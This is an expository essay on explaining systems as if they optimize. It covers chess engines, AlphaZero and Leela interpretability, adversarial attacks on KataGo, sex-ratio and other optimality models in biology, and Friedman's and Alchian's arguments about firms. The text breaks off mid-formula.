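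"Because it wins" is a good answer to someone who asks why an engine didn't leave its queen where the opponent could take it. It is much less useful to someone who asks why the engine moved a knight when moving a rook would also have been reasonable. Saying that the knight move gives a better chance of winning only repeats that the engine rated it higher. The person wants to know what the knight move achieves that the rook move doesn't.

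Press and Golubev tested whether language models could explain why one chess move is better than another. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gave a modest advantage (a winning chance of about 57% to 61%) and another move lost that advantage. Stockfish 18 then played on from both moves. Each language model saw four positions that followed the best move and four that followed the weaker one, and had to name a feature present only in the first group.

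They then checked the feature on 24 new positions. In eight of these, play had begun with the best move but a later mistake had lost the advantage. One proposed feature, a black pawn on d6, separated the two groups but was still present after the advantage was lost, so it couldn't have been the reason for the advantage. When asked directly, the eight models had average scores between 3% and 17%. Their average scores rose to between 17% and 30% with a method that first collected features more common in winning positions than in losing ones and then chose from that list.

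Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the newer one in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev don't claim that their features play any part in Stockfish's calculations. As *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out, an explanation can be plausible without being correct or faithful.

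### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame tablebase is a complete list of the positions with only a few pieces left, currently up to seven, together with the result of perfect play from each. A computer builds it by backward induction, which Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, describe as finding the best last decision, then the best one before it, and so on. In outline, the computer:

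1. marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move
2. marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent
3. marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and marks whatever is left as a draw.

By counting the rounds, the computer also learns how many moves the win takes.

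The table can prove the explanation "because it wins" for a winning move. Nobody can prove it for most positions with more pieces than the table covers. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) notes that chess remains unsolved, so an engine's evaluation is a strong reference but not ground truth.

The table also removes Vingean uncertainty, because anyone can look up both the result and the moves that secure it. Arbital's article accepts this exception for simple, closed games whose best play people already know. But the only reason the table gives for moving the king to one square instead of another is that the first move mates in 41 and the second in 43. Some wins take more than 500 moves, and for long stretches even a grandmaster would struggle to say what the moves are for.

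A more useful reason would cover many positions. For example, a player with a king and rook against a lone king should drive that king to the edge of the board. This rule is far shorter than the table, and a person can apply it to positions they have never seen. Press and Golubev's scores were low because few of the features they tested worked on new positions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

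Researchers can also look for reasons inside an engine. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero's network, although the program was trained without human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that humans don't already have.

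They started from AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations and ends up preferring one. Each position along a continuation produces a list of numbers *z* inside the network. Schut and colleagues looked for another list *v*, representing a concept, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ from a worse one. In other words, the concept has to be at least as strongly present throughout the line AlphaZero chose. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero's plans avoid. Many lists can satisfy such conditions, so they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

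Schut and colleagues rejected most of the candidate concepts as not worth teaching. They kept a concept only if an early version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. Before being taught, this early version also had to agree with the final one on less than 20% of the concept's positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were no more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

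Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
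| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from choosing AlphaZero's move, which counted as the correct answer, 25% of the time to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the larger error. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves.

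One of the puzzles shows what a reason for preferring a move can look like. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White better because the black king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but White would be lost if the pawn weren't there. The detour to g5 was therefore worthwhile because it made the sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues found it harder to say what this puzzle had in common with others that illustrated the same concept.

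### Learned look-ahead in Leela

Leela normally searches, but its policy network can also choose a move in a single pass, without trying out continuations. Such a network might recognize good moves by their appearance alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's network sometimes represents later moves too.

They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In each, they looked for traces of the third move in the solution, counting each player's turn as one move. That is, Leela moves, the opponent replies, and Leela moves again. They found three kinds of evidence:

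- **Important squares.** The network keeps separate information for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the information for one square with what the network computes on a slightly altered board. Doing this to the square where the third move would land weakened the network's preference for the correct first move, by an average amount that would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect.
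- **A path back to the present.** One component often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- **A readable plan.** A simple classifier could predict the third move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

They chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so their result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh. He also found that the network considers more than one line of play and that the components involved vary a lot with the type of position.

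The network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the solution first at a middle layer but not at the final one. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

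Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They also checked whether training might have taught it to avoid the solutions. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and on these puzzles the search put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. So the fault was in what the network had learned, not in its training target. The full engine also finds these solutions if it has enough time to search.

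*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case in another of Leela's networks. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper traces this to the network overvaluing the defence of one of White's own pawns. Someone who knew only that the network plays to win would have predicted checkmate with near certainty, and learning of its bias toward safety would have made them less sure.

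### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The aim of winning can also fail to predict the result. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet they beat it in over 97% of games, even when it searched enough to be superhuman. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The best-known method leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it.

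These opponents are bad at Go and lose to amateurs, but they can beat KataGo, which can beat any human who plays normally. A single rating for each player can't represent this cycle. The third step of the argument for Vingean uncertainty assumes that a player who is stronger against most opponents will also beat a given weak one, which is false here. Human experts have also copied these opponents' strategy and beaten several superhuman programs with it.

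Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original network design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

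| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Search steps per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo needs only about 64 search steps to play at a superhuman level. The defenses helped against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, the defended copy beat nearly all the earlier attackers. One newly trained attacker won 81% of games against 512 search steps but only 4% against 4,096. But small changes to the ring made the attack work again, although humans find all the versions about equally easy to handle. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

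These losses show that KataGo's skill doesn't extend to positions it rarely or never met in training. They don't suggest that it has some aim other than winning. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is that such programs learn by playing against themselves, and so never face an opponent who thinks differently. Chess also has examples of distribution shift. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), a network rated 2750 in ordinary chess plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which keeps the rules of movement but shuffles the starting position.

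### Fortresses and composed puzzles

A fortress is a position in which one side has fewer pieces but the other can't break through. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one that a beginner could judge correctly. White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can keep moving the king back and forth. Stockfish still evaluates the position as winning for White. It scores the position as a draw only when its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game, after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The essay, which doesn't give the version of Stockfish, adds that Leela does no better.

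This error doesn't affect the result once the fortress is complete, because the game will be a draw anyway. It matters earlier, if Stockfish gives up a real winning chance by exchanging pieces to reach a fortress it evaluates as winning. According to a comment on the essay, the weakness has lasted because fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't improved Stockfish's results in its developers' test games enough to justify the extra code. So the goal of winning test games helps explain why Stockfish is bad at fortresses, though someone who assumed it would play every position well would have expected it to be good at them.

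Composers of chess puzzles look for winning moves that seem absurd, so their puzzles are a hard test for a program that selects in advance which moves to focus on. In Plaskett's puzzle, White wins by giving up a knight and then a newly promoted queen, while Black defends by promoting two pawns to knights instead of queens. Several grandmasters at a 1987 tournament failed to solve it before the former world champion Mikhail Tal did.

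Maharaj and colleagues tried a corrected version on Stockfish 14 and Leela. The checkmate is 29 half-moves away, but Stockfish found the winning first move only at a nominal search depth of about 40. The depth is nominal because Stockfish searches less deeply after moves that look unpromising, such as giving up the knight. Leela never found the win. It examined 60 million positions, but only 0.36% of them came after the winning move, while 92.4% came after a single losing move, partly because its network had rated the losing move as twice as likely to be best as the winning one.

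Stockfish 18, which Press and Golubev call the strongest chess engine in 2026, may solve the puzzle sooner. Its rating is poor evidence of whether it would, because positions like this almost never occur in the games that determine ratings.

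## Explaining organisms by what natural selection favors

Nobody defined an objective for animals and plants the way the rules of chess define one for an engine, but natural selection favors traits that increase fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. Biologists use this to work out which traits they should find. This is as-if optimization, because an insect doesn't have to want offspring or calculate anything for the reasoning to work.

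### How biologists build an optimality model

Geoffrey Parker's 1978 model of the yellow dung fly is a standard example. Males gather around fresh cowpats, where the females come to lay. A male mates with a female, guards her while she lays her eggs, and then looks for another. Parker asked how long the mating should last. His model has the four parts that any optimality model needs:

- a set of options, here every possible length of mating
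- constraints, here that searching and guarding take about 156 minutes per female, and that each extra minute of mating fertilizes fewer additional eggs
- a measure of fitness, here the number of eggs a male fertilizes per minute over the whole cycle
- a prediction, here the length of mating that gives the highest rate, which came to 41 minutes.

Real males stopped after about 36 minutes. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the share of eggs fertilized after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*kt*), with *k* chosen so that the best time is 41 minutes. Stopping at 36 then lowers the male's rate of fertilizing eggs by only about half a percent.

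Eggs per minute is a proxy for fitness, and it wouldn't work for a choice that also affects survival. McNamara, Houston and Collins describe a more general currency, reproductive value, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*. It is the contribution an animal in a given condition can expect to make to future generations. Suppose a bird that hides all day has a 99% chance of surviving but ends up hungry, with a reproductive value of 2.0. If it feeds in the open, it has a 95% chance of surviving and ends up well fed, with a value of 2.2. Hiding is worth 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98 and feeding 0.95 × 2.2 = 2.09, so the model predicts that the bird will feed.

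These models don't include genes. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that many biologists took Parker's model seriously even though he had no evidence of a gene for copulation time. They assumed that inheritance would not stop selection from reaching the best option, which is sometimes false.

### Why males and females are about equally common

Equal numbers of males and females are common, even though in many species males contribute only sperm and a population with few males would grow faster. According to Sober, John Arbuthnot argued that intelligent design explained why slightly more boys than girls are born each year. Darwin offered an evolutionary explanation in 1871 and withdrew it in 1874. Carl Düsing worked out a mathematical model in 1884, but most biologists now cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 version.

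If 100 females and 50 males produce 200 offspring, the average female has 2 offspring and the average male has 4, because every offspring has one mother and one father. While this imbalance lasts, a mother can expect 40 grandchildren from ten sons but 20 from ten daughters. Genes that lead parents to have more sons therefore spread, and males become more common. Once there are 100 of each sex, both average 2 offspring and having sons is no longer an advantage. If males become the majority, the same argument favors daughters. Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, call it a fundamental principle that the minority sex tends to have higher fitness.

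Once a population has equal numbers of males and females, a mother gets the same number of grandchildren from any mix of sons and daughters. Fisher's argument therefore predicts the sex ratio in the population but not in each family. For example, half the mothers could have only sons and the other half only daughters.

According to *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, Fisher argued that parents' total investment in each sex should be equal. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, a population of 100 females and 50 males is already at equilibrium. With the resources needed to raise one son, who will have 4 offspring, a parent can raise two daughters, who will have 2 each.

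The obvious rival explanation is that half of a man's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, which would give about equal numbers of boys and girls whatever selection favored. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, note that more boys than girls are born and that the numbers are about equal when people begin to reproduce. They suggest that this mechanism alone may therefore not explain the ratio. The evidence seems fairly weak, because higher mortality among boys could even out the numbers by coincidence. A better test would use animals for which selection favors an unequal ratio.

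### Explaining an end state without its history

Fisher's argument doesn't depend on how a population reached equal numbers of males and females. In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) used it to show that some explanations work without tracing the events that led to the result. An equilibrium explanation of a sex ratio shows that the population would have ended up near the same ratio from almost any starting point, so it doesn't need to list every birth and death that changed the ratio. The population might have begun with twice as many females as males, or the reverse, or lost most of its males in a drought.

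Selection can't reach the equilibrium sex ratio from every starting point. A population without males dies out, and selection can't change the ratio if parents don't differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. Sober lists such differences among the conditions of Fisher's model, along with random mating. Some objectives also lack a single equilibrium that selection can reach from anywhere. When Wolfram selected automata for long lives, selection could not reach some of the possible patterns from his starting rule.

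Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation is causal. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models explain even though they are too idealized to represent the actual causes accurately. Fisher's argument doesn't seem to be a clear case of this, because it identifies a cause: parents who produce the rarer sex have more grandchildren. We can use it to work out what would move the equilibrium, such as a change in the resources needed to raise a son, but not when a population reached equality, because it leaves out the order of events.

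### Sex ratios when brothers compete

The biologist William Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that many insects and mites produce far more daughters than sons. In some parasitic wasps, a few females lay their eggs in the same host. The offspring mate with each other where they emerge, and then only the daughters fly away. Mating isn't random here, and a mother's sons compete largely with their own brothers for a limited number of females. Hamilton called this local mate competition. If *n* unrelated mothers share a patch, the stable proportion of sons is

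(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

That gives 25% sons for two mothers, 45% for ten, and close to 50% for very many. For a single mother it gives zero, which biologists interpret as just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

Comparing two mothers who lay 20 eggs each shows where the formula comes from. One has 5 sons and 15 daughters, the mix the formula gives. The table shows how the other does with different mixes. Her genes leave the patch in her daughters and in the sperm her sons have given to females, so both count toward her total.

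| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 6 | 14 | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

With ten sons, she has two thirds of the males in the patch, but all the males share only 25 females. Male wasps develop from unfertilized eggs, so they inherit genes only from their mothers. Allowing for this and for inbreeding lowers the predicted proportion of sons for two mothers from 25% to about 21%.

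Much of the evidence comes from *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. A female who lays alone has mostly daughters, and one who lays where others have laid usually has a higher proportion of sons. It is harder to say whether the numbers fit the predictions. Orzack and Sober collected opinions of one set of *Nasonia* data that John Werren published in 1980. According to one book, the wasps met the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter". Neither had said beforehand how large a discrepancy would count as a failure.

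A strict statistical test doesn't settle the matter either. The formula predicts no sons for a lone mother, so a single son makes the usual measure of misfit infinite. Orzack and Sober therefore describe experiments that used a more lenient standard. Orzack and his colleagues bred 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each descended from one female, and calculated the correlation between each strain's sex ratios and the predicted ones. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. No strain's 95% confidence interval reached 0.95. Most strains followed the predicted trend, some more closely than others.

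Fig wasps are convenient for testing Hamilton's formula. Females enter a fig through a narrow opening, lay their eggs and usually die inside, so a researcher can open the fig later and count the mothers. In studies of fig wasps in Panama in the 1980s, Edward Allen Herre found that the proportion of sons increased with the number of mothers, as the formula predicts. He also found that wasps adjusted their sex ratios more accurately in species where the number of mothers per fig often varied. This makes sense if natural selection shaped the behavior, because selection can only improve responses to situations that the wasps actually meet.

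### The spandrels critique

The best-known attack on this way of explaining organisms is *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. A dome set on rounded arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces beneath it, called spandrels. In St. Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had made them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the same mistake about organisms, and compared them to Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who believed that everything was for the best. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he had never doubted natural selection, only the idea that it accounts for everything in the form of organisms.

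Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists split an organism into separate traits and invent a story for each. Their example was the human chin, which they described as the result of two parts of the jaw growing at different rates. If so, asking what the chin is for may be a mistake. Orzack and Sober accept that selection may act on a group of traits together, and say that a model of one trait is then wrong and needs replacing. In *Nasonia*, they counted three sex-ratio behaviors as one trait because some of the ratios were correlated. The complaint is a weaker objection to Fisher's argument than to stories about chins, because the mix of sons and daughters directly affects the number of grandchildren.

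Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive story fails, biologists simply look for another. If they always do, no evidence could count against adaptation. Dennett replied in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983) that this shows the pitfalls of careless adaptationist thinking but isn't a fundamental objection to it. He saw adaptationist reasoning as closely related to the intentional stance, where people can rescue the assumption of rationality in much the same way. *Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) goes further, arguing that the alleged defects are essential features of any research program based on a theory in which some quantity is always at a maximum or minimum.

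Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, defended optimality models as a way to test ideas about the constraints on a trait and how it affects fitness. The biologist assumes that selection has optimized the trait, so when a prediction fails, one of those ideas must be wrong. Orzack and Sober object that the assumption of optimality might be wrong instead. They see no reason to suppose that a model's failure always, or almost always, means that the biologist has misunderstood the constraints. But they don't side with Gould and Lewontin either, because stories about chance and constraint are just as easy to invent as stories about adaptation, and no easier to test.

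A revised model is more than an excuse for the old one's failure if it makes a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong. After the dung fly model's prediction was off by five minutes, Parker and Leigh Simmons built a version in which the best mating time depends on the male's size, with larger males finishing sooner. Other biologists could check this against flies of different sizes.

The spandrels stand for by-products. Blood is red because of the chemistry of hemoglobin, and probably not because red blood ever helped anyone to survive. The best way to answer the objection that a trait is a by-product is to look at how the trait varies. Fig wasps' surplus of daughters shrinks as more mothers enter the fig, and there would be no particular reason for this if the surplus were only a by-product of how the wasps develop. Fitness models are much more convincing when they predict changes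 like this than when they only explain a feature that every member of the species shares.

Chance can also spread a trait. To address this, Baum and Donoghue propose comparing how likely the trait would be with and without selection for its supposed role, in a book discussed in *Adaptationism and Optimality* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The comparison doesn't always help: Orzack and Sober cite a case in which models with and without selection predict exactly the same distribution of a trait, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for selection.

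The last complaint is that an organism's development and genes limit which variants can appear. Orzack and Sober answer that elephants can't escape predators by flying, but selection may still have given them the best escape available to them. Genetics is a more serious problem when it prevents the best available trait from spreading to everyone. People who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell gene and one ordinary copy have an advantage in parts of Africa where malaria is common. When two such people have children, on average only half of the children inherit the same combination. So selection can't give everyone the best combination, however strong it is.

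David Queller (1995) thought that others had answered these arguments effectively and that the paper's lasting appeal came from its rhetoric. He seems right about the replies, which show that claims of optimality can be tested. But he seems too generous to biologists, because the replies don't show how often biologists had tested such claims. Orzack and Sober went on to ask how many had done so.

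### Testing whether selection is enough

Orzack and Sober distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that selection played some role in the evolution of a trait, that it was an important cause, and that it is sufficient to explain the trait, with the organism having the best of the available options. They define adaptationism as the view that the third and strongest claim is true of most traits above the molecular level.

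To test the strongest claim, a biologist has to check the predicted numbers against the data, not just the direction of a trend, and show that individuals fit the prediction equally well. The second check is necessary because, for example, a population can have equal numbers of males and females even if no single family does. If individuals differ, something other than selection may be responsible. The *Nasonia* strains mostly followed the predicted trends but failed both parts of this test, so Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was important in shaping their sex ratios but did not make them optimal.

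They looked through hundreds of studies and found only one other set that allowed both checks. Its subject was a digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. Entering saves work but risks a fight with the owner, and it becomes less beneficial as more wasps do it. Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Alan Grafen calculated the stable mix of digging and entering. In New Hampshire, the wasps' behavior did not differ significantly from the prediction, and individual females did not differ significantly from each other. The model did not fit the wasps in Michigan.

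The New Hampshire result is a success, but the check for differences between individual females was fairly weak. A female makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. Even if every female dug with a probability of one half, 39% of them would dig four times or fewer, or eight times or more. With so much random variation, real differences between females could easily go unnoticed. Orzack and Sober warn that small samples favor the conclusion that a trait is optimal.

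They suggested that 40 or 50 well-designed studies might settle the general question. They would accept adaptationism if, for example, 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal. In *Testing Adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (2017) call both the hypothesis and the method "seriously flawed". A simple tally is weak evidence because biologists choose which traits to study. They tend to model traits that clearly matter for reproduction, so a high success rate might not apply to the rest of the organism.

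Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom mean that selection is the only important influence on a trait. More often, they use a model to represent what selection contributed. This weaker claim still allows useful predictions. Someone who knows Hamilton's formula can expect a larger share of sons in a fig with ten mothers than in a fig with two, even if the exact percentages are off.

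### When selection is too weak to optimize

Selection can fail to produce the best trait because the benefit is too small. Some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, so the frequency of a gene changes at random from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. Its strength depends on the effective population size, *N*, which is the size of an idealized population in which chance would have the same effect. *N* can be far below the actual number of individuals. Estimates for humans are often around 10,000, because our ancestors were few for a long time.

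A new gene variant that makes no difference to fitness has a chance of 1 in 2*N* of eventually taking over the population. Suppose that each copy of a variant raises fitness by a small fraction *s*. According to a formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived, this multiplies its chance by about

4*Ns* / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

For a harmful variant, *s* is negative. The table compares helpful variants with equally harmful ones.

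| Size of the effect on fitness | Helpful variant | Harmful variant |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of 1/(2*N*) | 1.10 times the neutral chance | 0.90 times |
| 1/(2*N*) | 2.3 times | 0.31 times |
| Ten times 1/(2*N*) | 20 times | 0.00000004 times |

When a variant's effect on fitness is well below 1/(2*N*), good and bad variants spread almost equally often, so knowing what selection favors barely helps predict which will take over. When the effect is well above 1/(2*N*), harmful variants have practically no chance of taking over, but most helpful variants still disappear by chance while they are rare. With an effective population of 10,000, a variant in the bottom row has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over.

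When *N* is 10,000, the threshold is 0.005%. The dung flies' five-minute error lowers a male's fertilization rate by about 0.5%, which is 100 times the threshold. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain the error unless the effective population is very small, so Parker reasonably looked for something missing from the model.

The geneticist Michael Lynch used this limit to explain mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection generally favors copying DNA more accurately. But each improvement leaves fewer errors to remove, so the next one brings a smaller benefit. According to Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis, a species' copying accuracy stops improving when that benefit becomes too small for selection to overcome random genetic drift.

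In an invented example of the barrier, a microbe reproduces without sex and has one copy of each gene, so the threshold is 1/*N* instead of 1/(2*N*). It starts with 0.001 harmful mutations per generation, and each improvement halves that number. The benefit of an improvement is roughly the number of harmful mutations it prevents, so the first is worth 0.0005 and the second 0.00025. In a population of 10,000, the threshold is 0.0001, and only the first three improvements are large enough to exceed it. In a population of a million, the threshold is 0.000001, and the first nine exceed it. The larger population therefore ends up with a mutation rate 64 times lower, although selection favors a lower rate in both.

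Real mutation rates partly follow this pattern. Humans have about one new mutation for every 80 million letters of DNA per generation, while the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has a far larger effective population, has about one in 5 billion. The gap per cell division is much smaller, because many divisions separate a human parent from a child. Bergeron and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, compared the genomes of parents and offspring in 68 species. They found that the mutation rate per generation varied 40-fold and tended to be lower in species with larger long-term effective populations.

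This supports Lynch's hypothesis, but biologists usually estimate the effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. If they overestimate the mutation rate, they underestimate the population size, so measurement errors alone would produce some of the same pattern. Bergeron and colleagues also found that generation time and the number of offspring affect the mutation rate.

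A rival explanation is that accurate copying takes time and energy, and that each species has the mutation rate at which further accuracy is no longer worth the extra time and energy. This makes the mutation rate an optimum, whereas Lynch explains it as the lowest rate that selection could reach. Population size can help to distinguish the two explanations. If time and energy were the only limit, two species that needed the same amount of each for accurate copying, and benefited equally from it, should have the same mutation rate even if one were far more numerous.

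## Explaining firms and people as if they optimize

Economists often predict what firms and shoppers will do by assuming they maximize profit or utility, although hardly anyone does the calculations this would take. Milton Friedman defended the practice in a 1953 essay. He proposed that the leaves on a tree grow as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbors' positions, and knew enough physics to find the best place. This implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side, and both predictions are correct. His other example was an expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots very well by supposing he solves equations for the paths of the balls, though he may say he just figures it out.

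Friedman thought that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and chose whatever gave the highest expected profit. He supported this with the methodological claim that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He also made a separate empirical claim that competition drives out firms that behave very differently from profit maximizers, whatever their managers think they are doing.

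### Whether only predictions matter

The formula for an object falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Friedman didn't think the formula should be rejected just because air isn't a vacuum. He thought people should find out where it works, and he considered those conditions part of the hypothesis. But he admitted that he didn't know the conditions for his hypothesis that leaves are positioned as if each were trying to get the most sunlight.

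Knowing the mechanism helps with this problem. If someone builds a wall that shades one side of a tree, the leaves stay where they are, and their density changes only as some grow and others die. Leaves that could move would go to the best available place at once. Friedman gave this growth explanation and preferred it because it belongs to a more general theory. *Revisiting Friedman's F53* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2017) argues that people have seriously misread the essay, so it may be unfair to reduce it to the slogan that only predictions matter. In any case, the slogan seems wrong for anyone who has to predict what happens under new conditions.

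### Survival of the profitable

The economist Armen Alchian had already compared competition to natural selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), but he drew a weaker conclusion than Friedman. A firm survives if it makes a profit, and it can do that by being better than its actual competitors, even if no firm is doing as well as it could.

Selection can still make an economist's predictions come true when no manager follows the economist's reasoning. Alchian's example was a rise in wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the firms in an industry employ ten workers and spend $100 an hour on machines, while the other half employ five workers and spend $210. Each firm sells its output for $380 an hour. At a wage of $20 an hour, their costs are $300 and $310, so they all survive. At $30, their costs are $400 and $360, and the firms with ten workers eventually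 close. The average number of workers per firm falls from 7.5 to 5, even if every manager truthfully says they never adjust their workforce to wages.

Competition can select the cheaper method only if some firms already use it, and firms may not find it by trial and error. Alchian compared a firm making small improvements to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down to reach a higher one.

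Past success also has to predict future success. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, but the players who were ahead would be no more likely than anyone else to win the next toss. So a firm's survival for a hundred years is little evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started out.

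Selection can also be slow. If a better kind of firm starts with 1% of the market and grows 1% a year faster than its rivals, it needs about 460 years to reach half the market. With a 10% advantage, it needs about 48 years, and the best way to run a firm may change in that time. *Irrationality proofness* (2013) points out that compensation for a policy change, such as free carbon permits, can also protect a badly run firm from bankruptcy.

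According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization both claim Alchian's paper as support for their views. The evolutionary economists seem to have the better claim, because Alchian set out to do without profit maximization. He argued that when the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, so a manager can't use "maximize profit" to decide which action to take.

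### When markets select for maximization

Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested Friedman's claim with a mathematical model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002). When firms could grow only by reinvesting their own profits, selection favored the ones that maximized profit, as Friedman had said, but the economy as a whole did not necessarily become efficient. When firms could also attract outside investment, selection did not always favor profit maximizers.

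Investors' survival depends on what they maximize, so they can pursue their own objective perfectly and still be ruined. Consider a repeated bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it otherwise. An investor who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything each time and has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. An investor who stakes 20% each time can expect long-run growth of about 2% a round. The second investor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which Blume and Easley identified in 1992 as the rule that markets favor among people who save at the same rate.

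Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that this changes if investors choose how much to save and can trade on every possible event. Among equally patient investors, those with accurate beliefs then survive, whatever their attitude to risk, and those whose forecasts stay worse lose their share of the wealth. In 2006, Blume and Easley described how patience and accuracy trade off in such markets when total wealth stays within fixed bounds. The investors who survive in the long run are those with the highest value of

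ln β − D,

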